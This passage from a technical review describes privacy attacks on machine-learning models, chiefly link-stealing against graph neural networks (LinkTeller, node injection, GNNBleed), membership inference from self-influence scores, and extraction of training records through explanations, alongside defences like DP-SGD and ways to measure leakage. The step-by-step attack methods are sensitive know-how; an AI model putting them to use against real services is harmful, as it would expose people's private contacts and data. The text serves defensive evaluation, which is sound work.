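LinkTeller becomes less accurate as layers are added, because more unlinked nodes can then influence each other. With three-layer GCNs, precision fell from 71.8 to 45.7 per cent on twitch-RU and from 81.2 to 32.7 per cent on twitch-DE. Wu, Long and colleagues say the attack's performance drops "only a little", which seems an understatement. The AUC on twitch-DE was still 0.92, another case where a high AUC goes with many false links. Even so, when the attacker guessed a quarter of the true density on that graph, about three in four of the inferred links were correct.

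The attack did much worse against graph attention networks (GATs), which use the nodes' features to decide how much weight each neighbour gets. On PPI, precision was 12.7 per cent and recall 12.8 per cent. Changing a node's features in a GAT also changes the attention weights around it, which makes the node's influence harder to measure. But these GATs had three layers and the GCNs on PPI had two, so the extra depth may explain part of the gap. Wu, Long and colleagues expect that an attack tailored to attention would do better, so switching to a GAT can't be relied on as a defence.

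LinkTeller also doesn't work on models with randomized predictions, such as a version of GraphSAGE that samples a few neighbours for each query. The sampling alters the predictions even when the attacker changes nothing. An attacker could presumably average over repeated queries, but this would require many more of them.

### How many queries it takes

The algorithm makes two queries for each node it tests, one before the change and one after. For 500 nodes it makes 1,000 queries, each returning predictions for the whole set. If the graph and the model stay fixed, the query before the change returns the same predictions every time, so the attacker could make it once and need only 501 queries in total. In the researchers' tests, an attack on 500 nodes took 11 to 31 seconds, depending on the graph.

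Bob submits the same users repeatedly, slightly altering one user's numbers each time. Wu, Long and colleagues say this pattern would readily distinguish him from an ordinary customer, and they suggest limiting the number of queries about each node.

The altered features may look wrong. Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues (2023) point out in *Node Injection Link Stealing Attack* that many datasets have features with only a few allowed values. A feature that records whether a user likes a certain game, for example, should be 0 or 1, so a value of 1.1 is an error. A service that checks its inputs would reject LinkTeller's queries in their original form.

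There is also a more basic limit: a service that accepts only identifiers gives the caller no features to alter.

### Adding a node instead of changing one

Zari and colleagues propose an attack for someone who can't edit other people's data but can add a new node, for example by opening an account. The attacker can choose the new node's features, link it to any existing node, and ask for the predictions of existing nodes by identifier. To find a target's neighbours, the attacker records the predictions for a set of nodes, links a new node to the target, and asks for the predictions again. Nodes whose predictions change by more than some threshold are probably the target's neighbours. The change is the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new class probabilities.

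In the two-layer version of the four-person model, suppose the attacker adds a fifth person, E, with a feature of 1 and a link to C. B's output rises by 0.05 and D's by 0.08, while A's doesn't change. The attacker has found both of C's neighbours, B and D, whereas LinkTeller made a mistake on the same model.

The theorem about distance explains the improvement. In a two-layer model, the new node's features reach only the target, in one step, and the target's neighbours, in two, so two nodes that share a contact no longer look directly linked. The attacker still needs a threshold because, under Kipf and Welling's scaling, linking a new node to the target slightly changes the weights of the target's other links, which can cause small shifts one step further out.

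| Graph | Layers | LinkTeller precision / recall | Node injection precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| twitch-FR | 2 | 84.1 / 78.2 | 99.1 / 99.6 |
| twitch-RU | 2 | 71.8 / 78.5 | 96.5 / 98.3 |
| Flickr | 2 | 33.8 / 32.1 | 99.1 / 95.8 |
| twitch-FR | 3 | 50.1 / 46.6 | 85.1 / 81.6 |
| twitch-RU | 3 | 45.7 / 50.0 | 78.8 / 76.4 |

*Percentages for samples of 500 nodes, from Zari and colleagues.*

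Node injection was less accurate against three-layer models, as the theorem would predict, because the new node's features then also reach the neighbours of the target's neighbours. Node injection still did about as well against three layers as LinkTeller did against two.

The Flickr result casts doubt on the earlier explanation for LinkTeller's poor performance there. Zari and colleagues trained their models by the same procedure and recovered nearly all the links, so the Flickr model's predictions did depend on those links. LinkTeller was probably a weak way of measuring that dependence. A defender who tests a model only with LinkTeller cannot conclude from a low score that its links are safe.

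These figures somewhat overstate the new attack's performance, because the researchers tried many thresholds and reported the one with the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall). Choosing that threshold requires knowing the true links, which a real attacker wouldn't know. The gap between neighbours and other nodes may be wide enough in two-layer models for a rough threshold to work, but the reported numbers are best read as an upper limit.

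How well the attack works depends on the features that the attacker gives the new node.

| Features of the new node | Features the attacker must already know | twitch-FR | twitch-RU | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | None | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Highest value of each feature among nodes outside the target's class | Those of all the sampled nodes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Copy of a node that the model confidently puts in another class | Those of the copied node | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
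| Copy of the target | Those of the target | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| All zeros | None | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

*F1 scores against two-layer models, from Zari and colleagues.*

Setting every feature to one, the simplest choice, worked almost as well as any other and requires no knowledge of anyone's data. It would also be conspicuous, since on Twitch the account would have all 3,170 possible features. Copying a real user from another class gives a more believable account and still worked well. Even a node with all-zero features revealed some links, presumably because adding a link changes the weights of the links around it. Checking new accounts for strange features would therefore make the attack harder but wouldn't stop it.

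The attack needs a new node for each target, so mapping the links among 500 people would take 500 new nodes. Zari and colleagues themselves call it debatable whether this is practical for a whole graph. Finding one person's contacts takes a single new node, which is a much more realistic threat.

The attacker must also be able to create the link, which is easy on a site where anyone can follow anyone but harder where the other person has to accept a request. The two papers differ on which case applies to Twitch. Wu, Long and colleagues describe its links as mutual friendships, while Zari and colleagues describe them as one user following another.

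*GRID* (Lou, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes another version that uses two new nodes, a and b, to test a single pair, u and v. The attacker links a to u and records the prediction for a, then links b to v and records the prediction for a again. If u and v are linked, b's features can reach a through v and u, and the prediction for a should change.

The attacker only queries a node that they own, which few services would refuse. However, the path from b to a is three links long, so by the theorem b's features can't reach a in a two-layer GCN. The only remaining effect in such a model is the faint change that v's extra link makes to the weight of the link between u and v. This version should therefore work best on models with three or more layers, where the other attacks work less well.

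| Attack | What the attacker changes | Whose predictions the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| LinkTeller | The features of existing nodes | All the nodes under test |
| One injected node | Adds a node and a link for each target | All the nodes under test |
| Two injected nodes | Adds two nodes and two links for each pair | Only the attacker's own node |

### Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

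Lou and colleagues developed GRID mainly to protect against similarity-based attacks, and they give two reasons for considering influence-based attacks less practical.

Real graphs keep changing, which can mislead the attacker. Suppose the attacker is testing u and v with two new nodes, and an ordinary user follows u between the two queries. This changes the prediction for a, one of the new nodes, and the attacker wrongly concludes that u and v are linked. On a busy site, such coincidences could produce many false links.

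How serious this problem is depends on how long the attacker has to wait between the two queries. At the speeds that Wu, Long and colleagues measured, LinkTeller's queries were about 10 to 30 milliseconds apart, so few new links would form in between. Repeating the first query for each node keeps the two measurements close together on a changing graph, though it seems wasteful on a fixed one. An attacker could also restore the original features and check whether the predictions return to their old values, since something else has changed if they don't.

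Injection attacks are more exposed to this problem because opening an account and creating a link takes longer. Limiting the rate of queries would also make the attacker wait longer. Since a single new follower can disturb many predictions at once, the attacker would do better to target quiet parts of the graph than popular users.

The second objection is that these attacks need nodes that were absent from training and are therefore unsuitable for transductive models. LinkTeller doesn't add nodes, so the objection doesn't apply to it as stated. Wu, Long and colleagues also tested it on transductive GCNs. At a cut-off equal to the true number of links, its precision and recall were both 99.5 per cent on Cora and 99.7 per cent on Citeseer and Pubmed. Ranking pairs of nodes by the similarity of their predictions gave 79 to 90 per cent. In later tests by Zari and colleagues, the injection attack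 scored at least 97 per cent on all three datasets, so a GCN trained on a fixed graph can evidently still process a changed one.

Those tests were balanced, however, so precision would be lower on a whole graph. LinkTeller's result on Cora implies that it accepted about 0.5 per cent of unlinked pairs, which across the whole graph would mean around 18,000 false links alongside 5,400 true ones. That is still far fewer than the roughly one million false links from clustering similar predictions, and an attacker could remove many of LinkTeller's false links by using a stricter cut-off.

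The tests also gave the attacker more access than a transductive service normally would. Callers who can send only an identifier cannot submit altered features. If the service computed its predictions at training time and looks them up for each query, callers cannot change them, so influence-based attacks fail. Similarity-based attacks would still work on the stored predictions. The objection is therefore right about many transductive services, but because of how they answer queries rather than how their models were trained.

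Anyone assessing a real system needs to check whether it uses a caller's change in a new computation on the private graph. AWS's Neptune ML doesn't do this by default, but it does in inductive mode. A social network built on that mode could give every new member most of what an injection attack needs by letting them sign up, follow people and see scores that depend on the current graph.

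## Inferring training records from their influence on the model

The attacks described so far look for links between nodes. Attackers can also use the influence of training records to infer whose data a model was trained on, whatever the type of model. Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, give the example of a model trained on HIV patients' blood tests to predict their reaction to a vaccine. The blood readings alone may not reveal the infection, but an insurer who learns that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has HIV.

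### Estimating influence without retraining

Koh and Liang's estimate of a record's influence follows from four steps.

1. Training chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss over n records. At that minimum, the gradient of the average loss (its slope with respect to each parameter) is zero.
2. Give one training record a small extra weight ε. The gradient of its loss, ∇L(train), now pushes the parameters away from the old minimum.
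3. The parameters settle where the rest of the loss pushes back equally hard. How hard it pushes back depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The parameters therefore move by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(train).
4. The loss on a test record changes by its own gradient multiplied by that movement. Dividing by ε gives the influence of the training record on the test record:

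−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

A negative influence means that giving the training record more weight would reduce the test loss. Removing the record changes its weight by −1/n, so the estimated change in test loss is the influence multiplied by −1/n.

Suppose a model predicts 30 minutes for every delivery, the average of ten past deliveries. The loss is half the squared error, so each record's gradient is the prediction minus the true time, and H is 1. One of the ten deliveries took 50 minutes, so its gradient is −20. A new delivery takes 40 minutes, so its gradient is −10. The influence is −(−10)(−20) = −200. Dividing by the ten records, removing the 50-minute delivery should raise the loss on the new one by 20, from 50 to 70. Recomputing the average without it gives 27.8 minutes and a loss of 74.7. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and it would be closer with more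 records.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single, clearly curved minimum, which isn't true of neural networks. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, measured the curvature of a small image classifier and found it close to zero in most directions and negative in some. When curvature is close to zero, inverting H produces very large numbers. The usual remedy, called damping, is to add a constant λ to each diagonal entry of H before inverting it.

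### Self-influence as a membership test

Self-influence is the same quantity when the training record and the test record are one record, z:

−∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In the delivery example, the 50-minute delivery has a self-influence of −400, while a 31-minute delivery would have one of −1.

Cohen and Giryes use this score to tell whether an image was in a classifier's training data. They found that the self-influence of training images was close to zero, although they had initially expected these images to have a large influence on the model's losses. Other images sometimes had extreme scores. Training images probably score near zero because a large network fits them almost perfectly, which leaves their gradients near zero. For an image outside the training data, the score mostly reflects how badly the model fits the image, rather than any real influence.

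The attacker guesses that an image is a member if its score lies between two thresholds and the model predicts its label correctly. To set the thresholds, the attacker needs some images known to be members and some known not to be. The attacker also needs white-box access, since the score depends on gradients and second derivatives. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, so Cohen and Giryes approximate H⁻¹∇L(z) without computing H in full.

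| Dataset | Training images | Members identified (%) | Non-members identified (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Best attack using only outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 99.6 | 90.6 | 95.1 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 100.0 | 55.3 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25,000 | 100.0 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 97.8 |

*Results against ResNet-18 image classifiers, from Cohen and Giryes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, and the last column is also balanced accuracy.*

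These models had overfitted badly. The Tiny ImageNet model classified every training image correctly but only about a quarter of new ones, so an attacker who guessed "member" whenever the model was right would already have scored 87.7 per cent. The delivery model, by contrast, cannot memorise anything, and a 50-minute delivery would have a self-influence of −400 whether or not it was one of the ten.

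The attack also wrongly flagged many non-members, including 45 per cent of those tested on the larger CIFAR-10 model. At that rate, if 100 of 1,000 candidates were members, it would flag all 100 members and about 400 non-members. Hiding the weights would not have helped the owner much, because an attack that used only the outputs did slightly better on two of the three largest models.

Training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image weakened the attack, because the model fitted the original image less exactly. Cohen and Giryes responded with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, that averages the gradient over several altered copies of the image. This restored the attack's accuracy but raised the time per image from 0.7 to 16 seconds.

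### Explanations that show training records

Some explanation tools justify a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. An attacker who sees such an explanation doesn't need a threshold, because every record it contains was certainly in the training data.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested how often a training record appears in the explanation of its own prediction. If it does, anyone who already has the record can confirm with a single query that it was in the training data. Shokri et al. used logistic regression models trained on about 2,000 records and measured each record's influence exactly, by retraining without it.

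| Dataset | 1 record shown | 5 records shown | 10 records shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog/Fish (photographs) | 16 | 24 | 28 |
| Hospital (patients) | 33 | 63 | 75 |
| Adult (income data) | 10 | 21 | 28 |

*Percentage of training records that appear in their own explanation, from Shokri and colleagues.*

Unusual records were often more exposed. With five records shown for each query, 84 per cent of the bird photographs in Dog/Fish appeared in their own results, as did the records of all the children under ten in the hospital data. Each training set contained only about eleven of these photographs or four of these children, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Belonging to a minority didn't always raise the risk. In the Adult data, Asian and Pacific Islander people were about twice as exposed as average, but Black people and people under 20 were less exposed. The researchers point out that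 few people in the last two groups had high incomes, which made their labels easier to predict from the rest of the data.

An attacker with none of the records can try to extract them. If the service also gives the influence values, the attacker can proceed as follows:

1. Submit an input and note which training record the service shows.
2. Submit slightly different inputs to see how that record's influence changes, and calculate where it would be zero.
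3. Submit an input from the region where it is zero. The known record has no effect there, so a new one appears.
4. Repeat, keeping to inputs where all the known records have zero influence.

Each record the attacker finds removes one dimension from the space left to search, so the method recovers roughly as many records as there are features. On Dog/Fish, with 2,048 features, it recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training records. On Adult and Hospital, with 104 and 127 features, it recovered only 4 to 5 per cent.

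A simpler method worked better on those two datasets. The attacker submitted each revealed record as the next query. Many starting points led to a cluster of records that appeared in one another's explanations. These clusters averaged 167 records for Adult and 228 for Hospital, or roughly a tenth of the data. About three-quarters of the Adult records could not be reached this way. Blind guessing was much less effective, finding only about 3 per cent of the Hospital records after 1,000 random inputs, with ten records shown each time.

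These models were small. As the training set grew, the share of self-revealing records fell slowly but their number rose, so a large dataset doesn't make this kind of explanation safe.

### Scores that leak without showing a record

A company may publish numbers about training data instead of the data itself. Data valuation, for instance, scores each record by how much it improves a model, sometimes to decide what to pay its owner. A record's score also depends on the other records in the dataset. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) demonstrates an attack that uses changes in these scores to infer whether a particular record is in the dataset.

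*Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) shows that private data can leak even when it is never used for training. In the paper's setting, a company uses a small private dataset only to choose useful examples from a large public pool, then trains a model on the chosen examples. The attacker tries to find out which private records guided the choice. One selection method, TRAK, scores each public example by its average estimated influence on the private records. Because the score is an average, an attacker who can compute each candidate private record's contribution can solve linear equations to find the combination of candidates that best fits the published scores.

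Attacks on TRAK scores did little better than guessing in the main experiments, but in a test with 1,000 private CIFAR-10 images, an attacker who accepted a 1 per cent false-positive rate identified every member. The small size of the private set probably explains much of the difference. Each record contributes more to the average of a small set, and Wahdany and colleagues found TRAK generally more vulnerable on small sets. This is a problem for hospitals or banks, which might use this approach because they have little data.

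### Which defences apply

Altering a model's outputs cannot stop an attacker who holds the weights. MemGuard, for example, adds noise to each prediction vector before the service returns it, but someone with the weights can run the model without that step and compute the original predictions and gradients. To protect the training data from this attacker, the owner has to change the weights, which means changing how the model is trained.

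Withholding record-based explanations stops the attacks of Shokri and colleagues, because a caller can't reconstruct the explanations without the training records. It doesn't prevent membership inference from the predictions. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and concluded that each defence blocks only some of the ways an attacker can get an explanation. If a service stops providing feature-based explanations, which rank the parts of an input by importance, attackers can build their own. They can also steal an explanation that someone else has saved or shared. Some feature-based explanations may still be a safer substitute for showing records. Shokri and colleagues found that attacks using two such methods, LIME and SmoothGrad, did no better than guessing, though they suspect this is partly because these explanations describe the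 model less faithfully.

The main defence for the weights is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, averages their gradients and adjusts the parameters. DP-SGD changes each step:

1. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
2. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a fixed limit.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
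4. Divide by the batch size and adjust the parameters.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the parameters in a step, and the noise hides movements of that size. Over all the steps, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of exp(ε), where ε is the privacy budget, apart from a small allowance δ. If δ is negligible, an attacker with a 1 per cent false-positive rate can identify at most 2.7 per cent of members when ε is 1 and 55 per cent when ε is 4. When ε is 10, there is practically no limit. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the weights, but it doesn't cover records that the service shows in an explanation.

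Measured leakage can be much lower than the guarantee allows. Wahdany and colleagues added noise to the averaged gradients that TRAK uses. The share of members identified at a 1 per cent false-positive rate fell from 100 per cent to 33.2 per cent at ε = 100 and 1.7 per cent at ε = 10. These results are evidence that the noise protects against the attacks they tried, but not against every possible attack. They leave a full study of how the noise affects usefulness to later work. They also tried removing the most vulnerable private records, but this didn't prevent leakage because others became exposed in their place.

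*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) uses influence functions to find vulnerable records, estimating each record's risk without training shadow models. The results on removal suggest that an owner should use these scores to check a defence rather than to choose which records to delete.

Publishing private influence scores is harder than training a private model. The noise has to hide the largest effect any record could have, but most influence scores are tiny and a few are huge. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran measured typical scores of around 0.00001 and some outliers of around 10. Clipping the gradients helped, but the noise needed was still larger than the average score. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* avoids the problem by using a simple nearest-neighbour model and ignoring training records beyond a set distance, which limits the effect of each record.

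Another option is TracIn, which scores a training record by comparing its gradient with the test record's on several versions of the model saved during training. If the owner used DP-SGD, these saved versions are already differentially private, so giving someone the score of their own record reveals little about other people's records. The owner still can't publish the scores of all the training records, because computing each score uses the raw record.

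Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran measured how DP-SGD affects these scores on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. They listed the 100 most influential training images for each test image and compared the lists from models trained with clipping alone and with clipping plus noise.

| Privacy budget ε | Overlap between the two lists (%) |
|---|---|
| 68 | 52 |
| 7 | 46 |
| 4 | 47 |

*TracIn results, from Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran.*

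Even very weak privacy changed about half of the list, and much stronger privacy changed little more. By contrast, accuracy at finding mislabelled training images fell only slightly. These figures measure the quality of the scores, not of the model's predictions. To measure how much DP-SGD reduces prediction accuracy, an owner needs to train the model with and without it and compare the two on new data. Rare groups are worth checking separately because unusual records tend to have large gradients, which clipping shrinks most.

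### When the training records are linked

Membership inference works differently when the records are nodes in a graph, because each training node also affects how the model fits its neighbours. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) derives the best possible test for an attacker who knows the full graph and can query the model, but doesn't know which nodes were used for training.

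For independent records, the test compares the target model's loss on a record with the losses of shadow models. For a node v, it replaces that loss with

loss(v) + Σ [loss(u with v present) − loss(u with v absent)]

where the sum covers the training nodes u that are close enough to v for its features to reach them. The attacker queries the model with and without v's links and checks how the predictions for its neighbours change. If v was in the training graph, training fitted the neighbours' predictions with v present, so removing it should tend to make them worse. This is the influence of one node on another, used here to reveal membership instead of links.

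The exact test requires too much computation, partly because the attacker doesn't know which neighbours were in the training data either. Lassila and colleagues' practical version, G-BASE, averages over several guesses. They compared it with BASE, which ignores the neighbours' losses.

| Graph | AUC, BASE | AUC, G-BASE | Members found, BASE (%) | Members found, G-BASE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.815 | 0.774 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
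| Citeseer | 0.839 | 0.822 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| Pubmed | 0.572 | 0.630 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Flickr | 0.562 | 0.577 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| GitHub | 0.545 | 0.578 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

*Results with eight shadow models, from Lassila and colleagues. The last two columns allow a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, at which blind guessing would find 1 per cent of members.*

Using the neighbours helped on the larger graphs but lowered the AUC on Cora and Citeseer, presumably because the approximations hurt the attack more there than the extra information helped it. More shadow models made a bigger difference on those two graphs. With 128 of them, LiRA, an older attack designed for independent records, found 36 per cent of members on Cora and 48 per cent on Citeseer. A defender who tests a GNN should therefore run both kinds of attack, neither of which requires the model's weights.

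How the owner collected the training graph also matters. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (Khosla, 2026) compares choosing nodes at random with snowball sampling, which starts from a few nodes and repeatedly adds some of their neighbours. Random sampling breaks up a sparse graph. A random tenth of Cora's nodes had an average of 0.3 links each, compared with 1.7 under snowball sampling and 3.9 in the full graph. Snowball sampling keeps more of the structure but favours well-connected nodes, so an attacker who knows the method can guess that they are members before querying the model.

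Khosla also varied which links the query included. Adding the links between training nodes and other nodes made predictions for the other nodes more accurate and narrowed the accuracy gap between the two groups. In these tests, membership risk could rise or fall independently of this gap, although owners often treat a small gap as a sign of low risk. A defender therefore needs to measure the risk by running the attack with each set of links that a caller could plausibly supply.

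Even a careful attack test provides less evidence about differential privacy for graph nodes than for independent records. Auditors often use an attack's success rate to calculate a minimum value for ε, assuming that members and non-members are interchangeable. Suppose a model owner trains on nodes A, B and C from the path A–B–C–D. Replacing B with D removes both links among the training nodes and adds one between C and D, so the data for A and C changes even though both remain in the training set. Khosla proves that this can break the assumption when the training graph contains only the sampled nodes, so the usual calculation isn't generally valid.

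DP-SGD clips each node's gradient separately, but removing one node can also change the gradients of several others. The standard privacy guarantee for one record therefore doesn't apply to one node unless the model's owner also limits how many other nodes' losses that node can affect.

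## Measuring leakage and the cost of a defence

To judge a defence, a model's owner has to measure how many links an attacker can still infer and how much less useful the defence has made the model. The same model can look safe or badly exposed depending on how the owner measures leakage, so it is best to choose the procedure before seeing results.

### Running the test

1. State what the attacker knows and can do. List any background knowledge (node features, some of the links, a shadow dataset), what each query returns, how many queries the service allows, and whether a caller can change features or add nodes. Decide whether the links at risk are those in the training graph or those in the graph behind the query service.
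2. Split the data so that the target model's graph and the shadow dataset share no nodes. Draw the test pairs from the graph whose links are at risk, leaving out any pairs that the attacker already knows to be linked or unlinked.
3. Attack the model without a defence. Then run the same attack without the model's predictions, to see what an attacker could have guessed anyway.
4. Include both similarity-based and influence-based attacks, unless the service gives callers no way to change anything.
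5. Switch on the defence and repeat the attacks, then add an adaptive attack.
6. Vary the strength of the defence and plot leakage against cost.

For the second step, Lou and colleagues gave 40 per cent of the nodes to the target model and another 40 per cent to the attacker as a shadow dataset. They kept the remaining 20 per cent for defences that need to train their own classifier. They took the test pairs from the target model's training graph, because the attacker wants the links in that graph.

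Khosla's random samples of Cora showed that splitting a graph also leaves nodes with fewer neighbours. In a random sample of 40 per cent of the nodes, the average node loses 60 per cent of its neighbours, and a model trained on that sample may leak more or less than the one the owner plans to release. An owner who can get shadow data elsewhere should train the target model on the full graph.

The fourth step needs more than one influence-based attack, because LinkTeller does poorly against graph attention networks (GATs). *GNNBleed* (Song, Kabir and Mehnaz, 2025) describes an attack that works better on them. To test whether u and v are linked, the attacker adds one node linked to u and two linked to v, then changes the features of one of v's new nodes. The score is the change in the prediction for u's new node divided by the change for v's other new node. The division corrects for the altered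 node's weight at v, which varies a lot in a GAT. Against four-layer GATs, LinkTeller's F1 score was about 0.5, while the new attack generally scored above 0.8.

The altered node is three links from u's new node, so this attack needs a model with at least three layers. For a two-layer model, the single-node injection attack is a better test. If the graph changes during the attack, the owner should also try a version that compares the pattern of the two changes instead of their size. On changing graphs, that version reached F1 scores of up to 0.8, compared with around 0.2 for earlier methods.

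An adaptive attacker might retrain the attack classifier on defended predictions, or average repeated answers if the service adds fresh noise each time. If a defence pushes the predictions for linked nodes too far apart, the attacker can look for unusually different pairs. Lou and colleagues designed their defence to avoid this. Even a good adaptive attack gives only a lower limit on the size of the leak. An upper limit needs a proof, such as the one behind differential privacy.

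### What happens to precision when links are rare

Suppose an attack finds 84 per cent of the links and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the unlinked pairs. The table compares the attack's results on a balanced test with its results on a graph where one pair in a thousand is linked.

| | Balanced test | Realistic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Linked pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unlinked pairs | 1,000 | 999,000 |
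| Links found | 840 | 840 |
| False links | 160 | 159,840 |
| Precision | 84% | 0.5% |

The attack is equally good in both columns, but the second has 999 times as many unlinked pairs to get wrong. For graph density p, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If recall stayed the same, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 16 per cent to about 0.08 per cent for half of the flagged pairs to be real links.

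The attack can still do harm at a precision of 0.5 per cent, because a flagged pair is about five times as likely to be linked as an average pair. An attacker who already thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that two particular people are in contact could raise that estimate to 69 per cent if the attack flags them (using the same formula, with p set to 0.3). An owner should therefore calculate precision both for a search of the whole graph and for a short list of suspected pairs.

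### Why AUC can miss the most exposed links

Many of the thresholds that AUC covers would produce too many false links to be useful. Suppose a defended model reveals 2 per cent of its links with certainty and nothing about the rest. The certain links always outrank unlinked pairs and the others do half the time, so the AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. By this measure the defence looks almost perfect, but in a graph with 5,000 links the attacker has found 100 without a mistake.

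The remedy is to also report recall at a low false-positive rate. *Revisiting Asymmetries in Black-box Link Stealing against Graph Neural Networks* (Agbaje and Olufowobi, 2026) did this for attacks that compare prediction vectors, allowing one false alarm per thousand unlinked pairs. Blind guessing at that rate would find 0.1 per cent of the links.

| Graph | Pairs tested | Distance measure | AUC | Links found (%) |
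|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | All | Correlation | 0.926 | 20.3 |
| Cora | Same predicted class | Canberra | 0.554 | 10.9 |
| Pubmed | Same predicted class | Correlation | 0.734 | 0.1 |

*Results against a two-layer GCN, from Agbaje and Olufowobi.*

The attack in the last row is much more dangerous than the one in the middle row when judged by AUC. But at the strict threshold, the last-row attack did no better than guessing, while the Cora attack found about a hundred times as many links as guessing would.

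Even a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent is too high for finding links in a large, sparse graph. Across all 3.7 million pairs of nodes in Cora, the attack in the first row would flag about 1,100 real links and 3,700 false ones, a precision of 23 per cent. For half of the flagged pairs to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be roughly the graph density multiplied by the recall, or about 0.03 per cent for this attack.

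Measuring such low rates takes many unlinked pairs. With 5,000 pairs, a rate of 0.1 per cent is five pairs, so one more or fewer changes the measured rate by a fifth. The owner knows the whole graph, so they can easily draw 100,000 or more.

For some attacks, the most confident guesses are all correct. When Wu, Long and colleagues tested LinkTeller on Russian Twitch users with at most five links each, an attacker who estimated the density at a quarter of its true value found 33 per cent of the links with 100 per cent precision.

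### Which unlinked pairs to test

Most randomly chosen unlinked pairs are easy to reject because the two nodes are usually far apart in the graph and, if there are several classes, often belong to different ones. *VertexSerum* (2023) shows that linked and unlinked pairs are much harder to tell apart within a single class, and proposes reporting a separate AUC for same-class pairs. On Cora, the AUC for correlation distance drops from 0.926 for all pairs to about 0.75 for pairs with the same predicted class. The two prediction vectors in such a pair have their largest entry in the same position, so the distance between the vectors is often small whether or not the nodes are linked.

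This doesn't make links within a class safe. Agbaje and Olufowobi improved the attack by rescaling the predictions within each class, so that small differences in the minor probabilities count for as much as large differences in the main ones. On Citeseer, this raised the largest share of same-class links found at a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate from 22.1 to 36.6 per cent. The version that found 36.6 per cent had an AUC of 0.791, while the version with the highest AUC, 0.895, found only 16.9 per cent. An owner who chose the attack by AUC would therefore have underestimated the leakage at this false-positive rate.

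Song and colleagues used unlinked pairs that were harder to tell from linked ones. They picked 100 nodes in each graph and tested each one against all its neighbours and all the nodes exactly two links away. Similarity-based attacks scored an F1 of only about 0.2, while LinkTeller still scored above 0.8 against GCNs. The base rate probably explains part of the similarity-based attacks' low score, since most nodes have far fewer neighbours than nodes two links away.

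Tests on random pairs show how well an attacker could search the whole graph, while tests on pairs two links apart show whether an attacker who already knows someone's wider circle could pick out their direct contacts. An owner should report both, although Song and colleagues consider random sampling a flaw in earlier work.

### When some groups are more exposed

Average leakage can be low even when one group's links are easy to infer. *Disparate Vulnerability in Link Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social network where links between LGBT users leak more than others. An attacker could then more easily guess these users' sexual orientation from their friends.

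Zhong and colleagues tested GCNs and GATs on the Facebook, Pokec and Spammer social networks. They sorted the links by the gender of the two people, and in some tests by education or marital status instead. The attacker knew 20 per cent of the links and used them to train Attack-3 and Attack-6, two of the attacks devised by He, Jia and colleagues. The test used the remaining links and an equal number of unlinked pairs within each group. The researchers averaged the results of each experiment over ten runs.

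| Network | All links | Female–female | Female–male | Male–male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.810 | 0.888 | 0.875 | 0.748 |
| Pokec | 0.627 | 0.688 | 0.635 | 0.578 |
| Spammer | 0.641 | 0.561 | 0.613 | 0.786 |

*Balanced accuracy of Attack-3 against GCNs, from Zhong and colleagues. Blind guessing scores 0.5.*

On Spammer, the attack did far better than guessing on links between men and only slightly better on links between women, although the leak looks modest overall. On the other two networks, links between women were the most exposed, so an owner can't assume that a group at risk in one graph will be at risk in another.

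In all three networks, the most exposed group was the sparsest, meaning it had the smallest share of its possible links. This is probably because each neighbour matters more to a node with few neighbours. In the averaging model used for the four-person path, a person's only contact supplies half of that person's output, while each of nine contacts supplies a tenth.

To test the role of density, Zhong and colleagues added links to some groups and removed them from others. Being denser than the graph as a whole lowered a group's chance of above-average attack accuracy by 32 to 45 percentage points. Adding or removing links also changes how many neighbours people share, so the experiment doesn't isolate density completely. Group size made almost no difference, unlike in some studies of membership inference, where small groups were more exposed.

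A group's links can be more exposed on a balanced test yet be identified with lower precision in practice, because a sparse group has more unlinked pairs for each real link and so more chances for false alarms. The owner should calculate precision separately for each group, using that group's link density.

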